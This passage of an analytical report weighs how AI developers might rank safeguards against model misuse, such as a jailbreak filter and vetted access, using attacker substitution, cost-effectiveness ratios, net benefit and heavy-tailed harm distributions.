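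*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier in cyber tasks. The Institute had put that lag at six to ten months in tests from January to September 2025. At a four-month lag, the filter costs $85,714 per unit and restricted access $98,901. At seven months, restricted access is cheaper, at $69,231 compared with $73,171 for the filter. All four costs are below the limit, so which safeguard to buy depends on where the lag falls within the Institute's latest range.

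The calculation treats the lag as the time attackers need to switch, and Commey warns against doing that. An attacker also has to obtain the model, run it and turn its output into an attack, and benchmarks measure none of those steps.

### Who switches more easily?

There is some reason to expect skilled attackers to switch more readily than novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and it limits its concern to highly motivated malicious actors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk from the largest open models mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning those models takes hardware and expertise. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model developed by Moonshot. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators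 (specialised AI chips), which few novices own.

Novices can, however, use a rival company's hosted model, which needs no special hardware, or a smaller open model that runs on an ordinary computer. Price is no barrier either. The AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack costs, at advertised rates, roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

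Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative mostly pushes use into unmonitored channels. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Because the survey concerns employees breaking company rules, it supports the claim that people evade restrictions when a substitute is easy to reach, but it doesn't estimate how many attackers do.

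### Displacement in counter-terrorism and crime

Other fields have a longer record of where blocked attackers go. The best-known case is the metal detector, which American airports adopted in early 1973 after a wave of hijackings. From 1973 to 1976, 11 hijackings took place. The economist Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more without mandatory screening and with the risk of arrest held at its 1972 level.

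Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift Enders found as one-for-one, which would mean 100% substitution.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the net effect was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with full substitution, but also with a moderate net gain or loss that five studies couldn't detect. Four of the studies used data collected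 between 1968 and 1988, so they cover much of the same history.

These figures cover terrorists as a group. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) compares them with other hijackers, such as people who wanted a ransom or a free trip to Cuba. It uses records of 828 hijacking attempts before 1986 to estimate how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. After the measures of early 1973, the rate fell by about 63% for hijackers without terrorist motives and by about 47% for terrorists, though the estimate for terrorists was not statistically significant.

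The hijacking study is modest evidence that a visible barrier works less well on determined attackers, and it can't establish how much less. The researchers conclude that the policies they examined deterred ordinary hijackers and had no effect on terrorists. But the terrorist sample had only 123 attempts, so its estimate is compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The researchers describe the support for a difference between the groups as weak (z = 0.78, where about 2 is the usual standard).

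Studies of ordinary crime are more reassuring. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an analysis of 13 crime-prevention projects in which the crime that moved to nearby places tended to be smaller than the reduction the projects achieved. Hsu and Apel (2015) studied the same airport metal detectors in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*. They point out that prevention is often followed by falls in untargeted crimes, and argue that displacement depends heavily on the features of the incidents.

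But displacement is hard to detect. The review *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* combined 40 tests, most of which checked only whether crime had moved nearby. These tests miss offenders who move to another city or switch to another kind of crime, so they probably underestimate displacement for ordinary crime. Displacement may be greater for AI misuse, which isn't tied to a neighbourhood.

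A closer parallel is the market in DDoS-for-hire services, or "booters", which let people without technical skill pay to knock websites offline. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), earlier police operations against booters considerably reduced activity, but the effects were often short-lived and customers moved to other booters. In Britain, a few thousand pounds of online advertisements about the law held attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

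The airport studies suggest that determined attackers switch at high rates, and the booter market shows that novices switch too when the alternative is equally easy to use. A regulator comparing the filter with restricted access should therefore ask how good the nearest substitute is for each group. If rival companies guard their hosted models well and the best open models need a server room, skilled attackers will do most of the switching, and the filter will look better. If a rival leaves its model open to anyone, novices will switch too, and the filter will lose that advantage.

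Substitution can also exceed 100%. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that terrorists who turned from attacking facilities to attacking people may have caused fewer incidents but greater human harm. In the formula for risk removed, substitution above 100% makes that group's contribution negative. A safeguard could then do more harm than good, and ranking it by cost per unit of risk removed would make no sense.

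### Substitution speed in a model of AI release

Commey models a laboratory's choice among four policies: keeping an AI model behind controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it publicly, releasing the weights with default safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for the AI model at a random time. In the baseline, this takes attackers about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years, so controlled access delays defenders longer than it delays the attackers it is aimed at.

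The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so an attacker who hasn't yet found a substitute has the same chance of finding one in any given month. If attackers find substitutes at a rate λ per year and future harm is discounted at a rate ρ, then in a simplified version of the model, delaying attackers is worth a fraction ρ / (λ + ρ) of what it would be worth if they could never find a substitute. With the baseline values of λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.35, that fraction is 27%. If attackers find substitutes twice as fast, it falls to 16%.

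Because that value falls steadily as λ rises, the order changes at most once, when sophisticated attackers switch quickly enough for open release to beat controlled access. But if open release would empower enough opportunistic attackers, whom Commey assumes to have almost no substitutes, controlled access wins however quickly the sophisticated ones switch.

In the full model, Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Controlled access came first in 25.3% of combinations when the speed of sophisticated attackers' substitution was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, as controlled access came first in 2.5% of combinations when misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. These percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities.

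They also depend on the ranges the analyst chose. Controlled access won 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed every range and 32.3% when he widened them. None of the values comes from data. Among the things nobody has measured, Commey lists how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute and how much harm comes from attackers who could not act without easy public access. An analyst needs both measurements to work out which way substitution moves the ranking in the running example.

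### Where shared factors stop cancelling

A shared factor can leave the order unchanged and still determine whether any safeguard is worth buying. In the novice-heavy case, the filter is worth its cost if misuse causes at least $2.6 million of harm a year without safeguards, and restricted access is worth its cost if that harm is at least $4.6 million. Between those amounts, only the filter is worth buying. Since estimates of expected harm can vary more than a hundredfold, a developer may be confident that the filter ranks first without knowing whether to buy it.

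Cancellation also fails when the base rate and the attacker mix change together. A model that attracts professional criminals might face both more harm and more skilled attackers. With q = 0.4 and the same expected harm in both cases, the filter removes 59.2 units on average and costs $33,784 per unit, well ahead of restricted access at $46,154.

Suppose the harm without safeguards is ten times larger in the skilled-heavy case than in the novice-heavy one. The filter removes an expected 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 340 = 181.6 units, at $11,013 per unit. Restricted access removes 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 650 = 299 units, at $10,033 per unit, so it now ranks first. The order changes when the harm in the skilled-heavy case reaches 5.25 times the harm in the novice-heavy one. The probabilities of the two cases have not changed, but most of the harm to be prevented is now in the skilled-heavy case. A simulation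 that draws the base rate and the attacker mix independently will not show this reversal, even if it uses common random numbers. Averaging over rival models of how misuse leads to harm raises a similar problem.

Finally, attackers can respond to the safeguard, and then the base rate is no longer a shared factor. Dugan and colleagues found that the metal detectors introduced in 1973 reduced hijacking attempts on flights from American airports, while the tighter screening of 1972 did not. They suggest that would-be hijackers may not have noticed the earlier measure. If a publicised vetting scheme discourages people from trying and a filter doesn't, each safeguard faces a different number of attempts.

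*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models attackers who adjust to the defender's spending. In this Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to paying to find vulnerabilities sooner, to repair them faster after a break-in, or both. The attacker sees that choice and then decides how hard to search. A break-in happens if the attacker finds the vulnerability first, and it lasts until the defender repairs it.

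The attacker stops searching once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches vr/c, where v is what an open vulnerability earns the attacker per unit of time, r is how productive the search is, and c is what each unit of searching costs. The two defences reinforce each other because faster repair makes each break-in less profitable, so the defender needs less discovery to deter the attacker.

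Majumdar and Chavan then vary the attacker's cost and hold the price of each defence fixed:

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Defender's best investment | Does the attacker still search? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Faster repair only | Yes |
| 0.25 | Both, mostly faster repair | Yes |
| 0.6 | Both, mostly faster discovery | No |
| 4 or more | Nothing beyond existing defences | No |

The cost of attacking is common to both defences, as the base rate is in the running example, but it changes which defence is more cost-effective. When attacks are cheap, the attacker searches so hard that the defender loses many races to find the vulnerability, and does better to spend on shortening break-ins. When attacks cost more, a small increase in the defender's effort to find vulnerabilities can make the attack unprofitable.

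At a cost of 0.25, discovery alone and the best combination of defences both leave a 58% chance of a break-in, so ranking them by how often attackers get in would show no difference. But the expected time that the system spends compromised is 0.58 units under discovery alone and 0.25 under the combination.

Majumdar and Chavan's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to real attacks. The attacker in their game sees the defender's investment perfectly and responds optimally, which few real attackers could do. Real responses are probably slower and weaker, but even a partial response means an analyst needs a separate estimate of attack attempts for each safeguard.

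## Is cost per unit of risk the right quantity to rank by?

Two analysts who agree on every input can still rank the safeguards differently if one ranks by cost per unit of risk removed and the other by net benefit. Suppose skilled attackers cause 60% of the harm in the running example. The filter then removes 48 units for $2 million, and restricted access removes 65 units for $3 million. The filter costs less per unit ($41,667 against $46,154), but restricted access has the higher net benefit ($3.5 million a year against $2.8 million).

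### The price of the extra units

Cost per unit compares each safeguard with doing nothing. A developer choosing between the two wants to know what the extra $1 million for restricted access would buy. Health economists answer this with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the difference in cost between two options divided by the difference in effect:

incremental ratio = (C₂ − C₁) / (E₂ − E₁) = $1 million / (65 − 48) = $58,824 per extra unit

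The extra 17 units cost $1 million, which is more per unit than the average for either safeguard. They are still worth buying for a developer who will pay $100,000 per unit, because that developer values them at $1.7 million. The $0.7 million gain is the difference in net benefit between the two safeguards.

Restricted access and the filter break even when the share of skilled harm is two-thirds by cost per unit of risk removed, but one-half by net benefit, so the two measures disagree over a fairly wide range. Below about 36%, restricted access costs more and removes less risk than the filter, so choosing it would not be justified however much one were willing to pay per unit of risk removed.

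A drawback of ranking by net benefit is that the order depends on quantities that cancel out of the ratio. If the developer will pay only $50,000 per unit, the extra 17 units from restricted access are too expensive and the filter ranks higher. The filter also ranks higher at the $100,000 limit if misuse causes half as much harm as the developer thought, because restricted access then adds only 8.5 units, at $117,647 each.

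Health economists disagree about whether to report incremental cost-effectiveness ratios or net benefit. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, calls the ratios unnecessary because net benefit serves the same purpose. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, replies that both identify the same best option, but the ratio lets readers apply their own limit on the cost per year of healthy life. He describes American studies that assumed a limit of $200,000 and called treatments cost-effective at well over $100,000. An analyst who publishes only net benefit builds an assumed limit into every figure.

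But O'Mahony also concedes that options with equal ratios can cause unequal losses. If two upgrades each cost $150,000 per extra unit, against a limit of $100,000, buying one that adds 0.2 units wastes $10,000, while buying one that adds 20 units wastes $1 million. He cites a review in which nearly a third of cost-effectiveness studies of bowel cancer screening did not calculate results incrementally. A common form of this mistake is to compare every option with no treatment, and ranking safeguards by cost per unit encourages it.

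### Averaging the ratios or dividing the averages

When the attacker mix is uncertain, an analyst can average a safeguard's cost per unit of risk removed across the cases, weighted by their probabilities (the mean ratio), or divide its cost by the expected risk removed (the ratio of means). Let q, the probability of the skilled-heavy case, be 0.7. The filter's mean ratio is 0.3 × $26,316 + 0.7 × $58,824 = $49,071 per unit. Its expected risk removed is 0.3 × 76 + 0.7 × 34 = 46.6 units, so its ratio of means is $42,918 per unit. Restricted access costs $46,154 per unit in both cases, so it beats the filter on the mean ratio and loses to it on the ratio of means.

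| Calculation at q = 0.7 | Filter | Restricted access | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | $49,071 | $46,154 | Restricted access |
| Ratio of the means | $42,918 | $46,154 | Filter |
| Expected net benefit | $2.66 million | $3.5 million | Restricted access |

At q = 0.4, the filter ranks first by all three. The two ratios disagree when q is between about 0.61 and 0.78.

Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, argue for the ratio of means. They show that it follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas the mean ratio is internally inconsistent and can recommend inefficient choices. If a developer faced this choice ten times, with the novice-heavy case true in three of them, it would spend $20 million on filters and remove 466 units. That is $42,918 per unit, which is the ratio of means. The mean ratio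 gives the skilled-heavy case 70% of the weight because that case is 70% likely, although it accounts for only about 51% of the units the filter is expected to remove.

The mean cost per life saved can be much higher than the expected cost divided by the expected number of lives saved. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a post on a forum about comparing charities, describes a hypothetical $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Its mean cost per life is about $3,400, nearly all of which comes from the case where it saves one life. A donor who funded hundreds of such programmes would pay about $100 per life.

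One commenter on the post objects that the argument depends on repeated funding. If the programme always saves the same number of lives and the donor doesn't know what that number is, funding it repeatedly doesn't average out the uncertainty. The attacker mix is uncertain in this way, since a developer that buys the filter in a skilled-heavy world gets 34 units every year. But the expected number of units removed is 46.6 whether or not the uncertainty averages out, and a developer who cares about expected totals needs only that number. A developer can reasonably give the bad case extra weight, but should use a rule designed for that, because averaging costs per unit penalises the bad case by an amount that nobody chose.

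The table also shows that the safeguard with the lower ratio of means isn't always the right one to buy. At q = 0.7, the extra units from restricted access cost an expected $54,348 each, so a developer with a limit of $100,000 per unit should choose it even though the filter has the lower ratio of means. Restricted access also ranks first by mean ratio, but only by coincidence.

When costs are uncertain, the right ratio depends on whether the goal or the budget is fixed. The post originally recommended dividing expected cost by expected effect in every case, but its author later withdrew this. Suppose saving one life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990, with equal probability. A donor who commits to saving one life, whatever the cost, pays $1,000 on average. A donor who spends a fixed $6,000, and can repeat the programme at the actual price, saves about 203 lives on average, or one for every $30.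 Similarly, a developer that commits to vetting every applicant should divide expected cost by expected risk removed, while one that gives its reviewers a fixed sum should average the risk removed per dollar. The running example has known costs, so the two approaches agree there.

### When the risk removed is near zero or negative

Ratios are least reliable when a safeguard might achieve almost nothing. Suppose the developer adds a 1% chance that attackers switch tools so quickly that the filter removes only 0.1 units, at a cost of $20 million per unit. The mean ratio at q = 0.7 rises from $49,071 to about $248,600, while the ratio of means rises only from $42,918 to $43,351. That 1% chance accounts for four-fifths of the new mean ratio, which now depends more on whether the analyst assumed 0.1 units or 0.01 than on anything known about the filter.

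In a simulation, the average ratio may never settle, because the closer a draw of the denominator is to zero, the larger the ratio. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, the plan for a trial of a pharmacist-led scheme to reduce errors, notes that the ratio of two distributions may not have a finite mean or variance.

Ratios of cost to risk reduction are not meaningful for ranking when they are negative. A safeguard that costs $2 million and adds 20 units of harm has a ratio of −$100,000 per unit, and so does one that saves $2 million and removes 20 units. Sorting safeguards from the lowest ratio up would put the harmful one at the top of the list alongside the ideal one.

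An incremental ratio can be negative even when both safeguards work. Restricted access removes 11 fewer units than the filter in the novice-heavy case and 31 more in the skilled-heavy case, so its incremental ratios are −$90,909 and $32,258 per unit. At q = 0.7 they average −$4,692 per unit, as though upgrading saved the developer money. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* states that an expected incremental ratio is interpretable only when there are two options and every difference in cost and effect is positive. The novice-heavy case violates the second condition because the difference in effect is negative.

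Fryback, Siegel and colleagues (1997) agree that analysts should not compute a ratio when one option could plausibly be both cheaper and better, and that a confidence interval doesn't fix the problem. Net benefit fixes it by multiplying the effect by a price instead of dividing by the effect. A safeguard that removes no risk has a net benefit of minus its cost, and one with the same cost that adds risk has a lower net benefit. Analysts can average these figures over any mix of cases.

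### Buying both safeguards

Suppose the developer can now buy both safeguards instead of only one, and that within each group of attackers the chance of beating one safeguard doesn't depend on whether an attempt beats the other. A novice attempt gets past both with probability 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035, and a skilled attempt with probability 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28. In the novice-heavy case, 80 × 0.035 + 20 × 0.28 = 8.4 units of harm get through, so the pair removes 91.6. In the skilled-heavy case it removes 76.9.

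In the novice-heavy case, the filter alone removes 76 units of harm and restricted access alone removes 65. These add up to 141, more than the 100 units of total harm, because the two safeguards stop many of the same attempts. Adding restricted access to the filter removes 15.6 more units at $192,308 each, over four times its cost per unit when bought alone. Adding the filter to restricted access removes 26.6 more units at $75,188 each.

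The last figure, $75,188, is under the $100,000 limit, but that doesn't justify buying both safeguards. Adding the filter to restricted access raises net benefit from $3.5 million to $4.16 million, while replacing restricted access with the filter raises it to $5.6 million. The $75,188 figure is relevant only to a developer that cannot drop restricted access.

To avoid such traps, an analyst treats every combination as a separate option, lists the options from cheapest to dearest, and strikes out any that another option makes pointless. *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* describes this procedure for different levels of coverage of the same treatment. Applied to the example, it gives:

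| Option | Annual cost | Novice-heavy case | Skilled-heavy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | $2 million | 76 units, $26,316 each | 34 units, struck out |
| Restricted access alone | $3 million | 65 units, struck out | 65 units, $46,154 each |
| Both | $5 million | 91.6 units, $192,308 per extra unit | 76.9 units, $168,067 per extra unit |

The filter drops out of the skilled-heavy case because each unit of risk it removes costs $58,824, while moving up to restricted access removes 31 more units at only $32,258 each. A developer willing to pay the filter's price per unit would always move up to restricted access.

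At $100,000 per unit, it is therefore best to buy only one safeguard, but which one depends on the case. At $200,000 per unit, buying both is narrowly best, by $0.12 million in the novice-heavy case and $0.38 million in the skilled-heavy case.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker organised enough to obtain a vetted account under a false identity is probably also better than average at jailbreaks. If the attempts that beat one safeguard largely beat the other too, the pair removes less risk than independence implies. In the novice-heavy case, the conclusion at $100,000 holds for any degree of overlap, since even with the least possible overlap restricted access would add 21 units at $142,857 each. In the skilled-heavy case, the filter could add up to 23 units at $86,957 each, so the developer would need to know how much the successful attempts overlap. A developer that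 relaxes its filter for vetted customers, as Anthropic does, would need a separate estimate for the combination.

### When a ranking by ratio is right

Ranking by cost per unit of risk removed gives the best result when the budget is fixed and the measures are numerous, small, divisible and independent. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* gives the rule of funding the measure with the lowest ratio first and moving down the list until the money runs out. This works because moving a dollar from a measure that costs $50,000 per unit to one that costs $40,000 and is not yet fully funded removes more risk.

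The two safeguards in the example meet almost none of the conditions the rule depends on. With a budget of $3 million and skilled attackers causing 60% of the harm, the rule picks the filter, and the remaining $1 million is too little to buy restricted access. The developer removes 48 units when it could have removed 65 by buying restricted access instead. If it could buy a third of restricted access with the remaining $1 million, and the two safeguards never stopped the same attempt, the rule would be right, because following it would remove about 70 units.

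The choice also depends on what the spare $1 million could do elsewhere. *The Value of Health in a Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Wouterse, van Baal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the limit on cost per unit. Under a fixed budget, it is the cost per unit of whatever the new purchase displaces. Under a flexible budget, it is what society will pay for a unit. If the developer's other safety work removes a unit of risk for every $50,000, the spare $1 million removes 20 units there, compared with 17 from upgrading to restricted access, so the filter is the better choice. But Wouterse and colleagues point out that in health care, people usually don't know what a new treatment displaces. Few AI developers probably know this about their safety budgets either.

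### League tables and their critics

Health economists have argued for forty years about ranked lists of this kind, which they call league tables. In *Setting health priorities*, Fox-Rushby, Mills and Walker trace the first British one to a 1985 paper in which the economist Alan Williams compared heart bypass surgery with treatments such as hip replacement. Williams called his data crude and published the details, but they complain that later authors were less open.

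In *Some guidelines on the use of cost effectiveness league tables* (1993), Mason, Drummond and Torrance checked the sources of a later table of 21 treatments. Twenty of the estimates came from six studies and one had no traceable source. Some studies compared a treatment with doing nothing, others with a minimal service, and others with a smaller version of the same programme. One drug for dialysis patients appeared twice, at £54,380 per year of healthy life if it cut deaths by 10% and £126,290 if it didn't extend life. The table gave only single figures, which the researchers thought conveyed false precision.

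Mixed baselines would be a particular problem for AI safeguards. One company might measure a classifier added to a model already trained to refuse, while another might measure vetting against a model with no protection. Vetting would look better in a combined table simply because there was more harm left to remove.

Birch and Gafni (2006) argue that incremental ratios cannot identify an efficient use of resources, and that using them in practice increases spending without evidence of more benefit. A limit on cost per unit allows every measure that falls below it, whatever the total cost. A stricter test requires the decision-maker to name what it would cut to pay for the new measure. In the example with 60% skilled harm, a developer moving from the filter to restricted access would have to find $1 million of existing safety work to cut that removes fewer than 17 units of risk.

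Defenders accept that indivisible programmes are a real difficulty, but say that many of the alleged failures come from misuse, such as treating rival options as independent or leaving inferior options in the list. Mason and colleagues argue that decision-makers will compare options whether or not anyone publishes a table, and that informal comparison would probably do worse. They would keep the tables but add sensitivity analyses and report costs and effects separately, so that readers can recalculate the results for their own setting.

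## How do rare, very large harms change the order?

The running example puts the expected harm from misuse at $10 million a year without specifying whether it comes from many small attacks or a few enormous ones. If one safeguard mainly stops small attacks and another mainly stops enormous ones, which one ranks higher depends on how much of the expected harm comes from the rarest attacks, which are also the ones analysts have the least data on.

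### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Human height doesn't have one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Financial losses often do. The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event causes more than x of harm is:

P(X > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x at or above θ

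Here θ is the harm from the smallest event and α is the tail exponent. At α = 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. At α = 1, they are only ten times as rare, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

The average harm per event is αθ / (α − 1). The worst fraction p of events are those above θ × p^(−1/α), and their average harm is α / (α − 1) times that level. Multiplying by p and dividing by the overall average gives their share of expected harm:

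share of the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

If harm per event follows a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the worst 1% of events account for 10% of expected harm at α = 2, 22% at α = 1.5 and 66% at α = 1.1.

When α is 1 or less, expected harm is infinite. Events ten times as large are at most ten times as rare, so events between $10 million and $100 million add at least as much to expected harm as events between $1 million and $10 million. Each further tenfold band adds at least as much as the one before it, so the total grows without limit.

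### Two safeguards with the same price

Suppose two safeguards cost the same. The everyday safeguard stops 60% of the attacks outside the worst 1%, and the catastrophe safeguard stops 60% of the attacks within the worst 1%. Neither stops any other attacks.

| Tail exponent α | Harm from the worst 1% | Removed by the everyday safeguard | Removed by the catastrophe safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 54% | 6% |
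| 1.5 | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| 1.18 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 21% | 39% |

The order reverses near α = 1.18, where the worst 1% of attacks cause half of the expected harm.

The filter and restricted access can also swap ranks. Suppose skilled attackers cause 20% of the harm from ordinary attacks but all of the harm from the worst 1%, and that total expected harm stays at 100 units. At α = 1.5, skilled attackers cause 37% of all harm, and the filter ranks first at $31,282 per unit, against $46,154 for restricted access. At α = 1.1, skilled attackers cause 73%, and the filter ranks second at $51,078. The filter and restricted access cost the same per unit at about α = 1.13 and have the same net benefit at about α = 1.27.

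### Why loss records rarely settle the matter

A record of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of including none of the worst 1%. A record without them would show no benefit from the catastrophe safeguard, even if that safeguard were the better purchase.

When rare harms are very large, a longer record reduces the error in the average harm only slowly. If harms vary only moderately, four times as much data halves the typical error. If they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent α between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of events. At α = 1.18, halving the error takes about 100 times as much data.

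If the true average is infinite, the sample average never settles as more data come in, and it may keep rising. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the average of any finite record is finite, so a finite sample average can't rule out an infinite true one.

The analyst could estimate α directly instead. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest events by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. If the tail really is Pareto, the standard error is roughly α / √k. To tell an exponent of 1.28 from the break-even value of 1.18, the analyst needs about 560 events in the tail. Chen and Wang's rule of thumb is to count only the largest 1% to 5% of a record as the tail, so the analyst would need at least 11,000 recorded events.

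Records of large cyber events are much shorter. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) started from a published list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years. With 24 events, an estimated tail exponent of 1.18 would have a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.65. The worst 1% of events cause 16% of expected harm if the exponent is 1.65, and expected harm is infinite if it is 0.7.

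The estimate can also depend on how many events the analyst counts as the tail. Chen and Wang describe share-price data for the telephone company AT&T in which the Hill estimate never settles as that number changes.

### Measured exponents

Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite average. They also cite an analysis of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, in which the exponents for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level.

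Because there are few catastrophes to study, Henderson and colleagues studied smaller events of the same kind. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that affected at least two organisations, along with four catastrophes that each cost $1 billion or more. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of victims made an event five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.70 and 0.85.

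They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data should happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. This assumes that the pattern in their data holds for events far larger than any recorded, and that the number of victims predicts losses well. The second assumption is only roughly true, since one of the four catastrophes ranked seventh by number of victims.

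Deaths in terrorist attacks have a lighter tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used records of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and report an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks that killed at least ten people. This is the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail exponent α, so α is about 1.4 and the worst 1% of such attacks should account for about 27% of the deaths. Using 2.4 as α by mistake would give 7%.

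Clauset and Woodard could not show that a Pareto tail was the right model. Two other distributions fitted about as well, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. Both have a finite average whatever their parameters.

The same dispute arose over epidemics, where it matters more. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in major epidemics over about 2,500 years and concluded that they have a power-law tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the exponent clearly below 1 and argues that risk managers should therefore not rely on the average.

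*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and finds that a distribution without a power-law tail could explain them equally well. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) adds that the fitted exponent rises steadily and eventually passes 1 as the analyst raises the death toll at which the tail starts. A log-normal distribution would produce this drift, while a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 generally would not. The evidence that epidemics have an infinite average death toll is therefore weaker than the original study implies, but 72 events can't rule out an infinite average.

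None of these records concerns AI misuse. SaferAI's study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists tail risk among its limitations. Its researchers think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts struggle to account for extreme events by intuition. They expect modelling the tail separately would improve the estimates.

### The dismal theorem

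Climate economists have argued for years about what to do when rare, very large harms dominate a cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman showed that a forecast can have a heavy tail even when the underlying process doesn't. Suppose that growth in society's consumption follows a bell curve, and analysts have to estimate the curve's width from past observations. Once they allow for the chance that the true curve is wider than their estimate, the forecast has a power-law tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it.

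Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. As collapses get worse, their probability falls as a power of their size on a logarithmic scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that size, so the product of the two grows without limit. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

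The infinity is easy to remove by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, as Weitzman does. He ties the minimum to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own collapse. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, 0.1%. The result is then finite but depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is strong prior knowledge that limits total damage.

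One of Nordhaus's three main replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) is that the theorem's assumption about very poor societies is unrealistic. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision.

The tail also has to be very heavy for the theorem to hold. In Nordhaus's simplified version of the model, a standard measure of risk aversion must be greater than one plus the Pareto exponent. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5 for large falls in output. At an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, but Weitzman's own illustration uses 2.

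This second reply is less reassuring for cyber losses. With an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7, the expected dollar loss is infinite even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

Nordhaus's third reply matters most for ranking safeguards. The dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but it includes no policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to expected harm. Similarly, if the most damaging attacks come from state agencies that always get past both the filter and restricted access, neither safeguard reduces the harm from those attacks, and the order depends only on the other attacks.

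The tail also cancels if both safeguards stop the same share of the worst attacks. But if the shares differ even slightly and α is 1 or below, the tail alone determines the ranking. A safeguard that stops 2% of the worst attacks and nothing else would rank above one that stops 1% of the worst attacks and every ordinary attack. Few people would accept that ranking, which is a good reason not to use unbounded expected harm when the tail is that heavy.

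The theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending either. *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) found that wherever Weitzman's measure applies, the optimal amount to spend on protection is finite. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

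### Putting a limit on the harm

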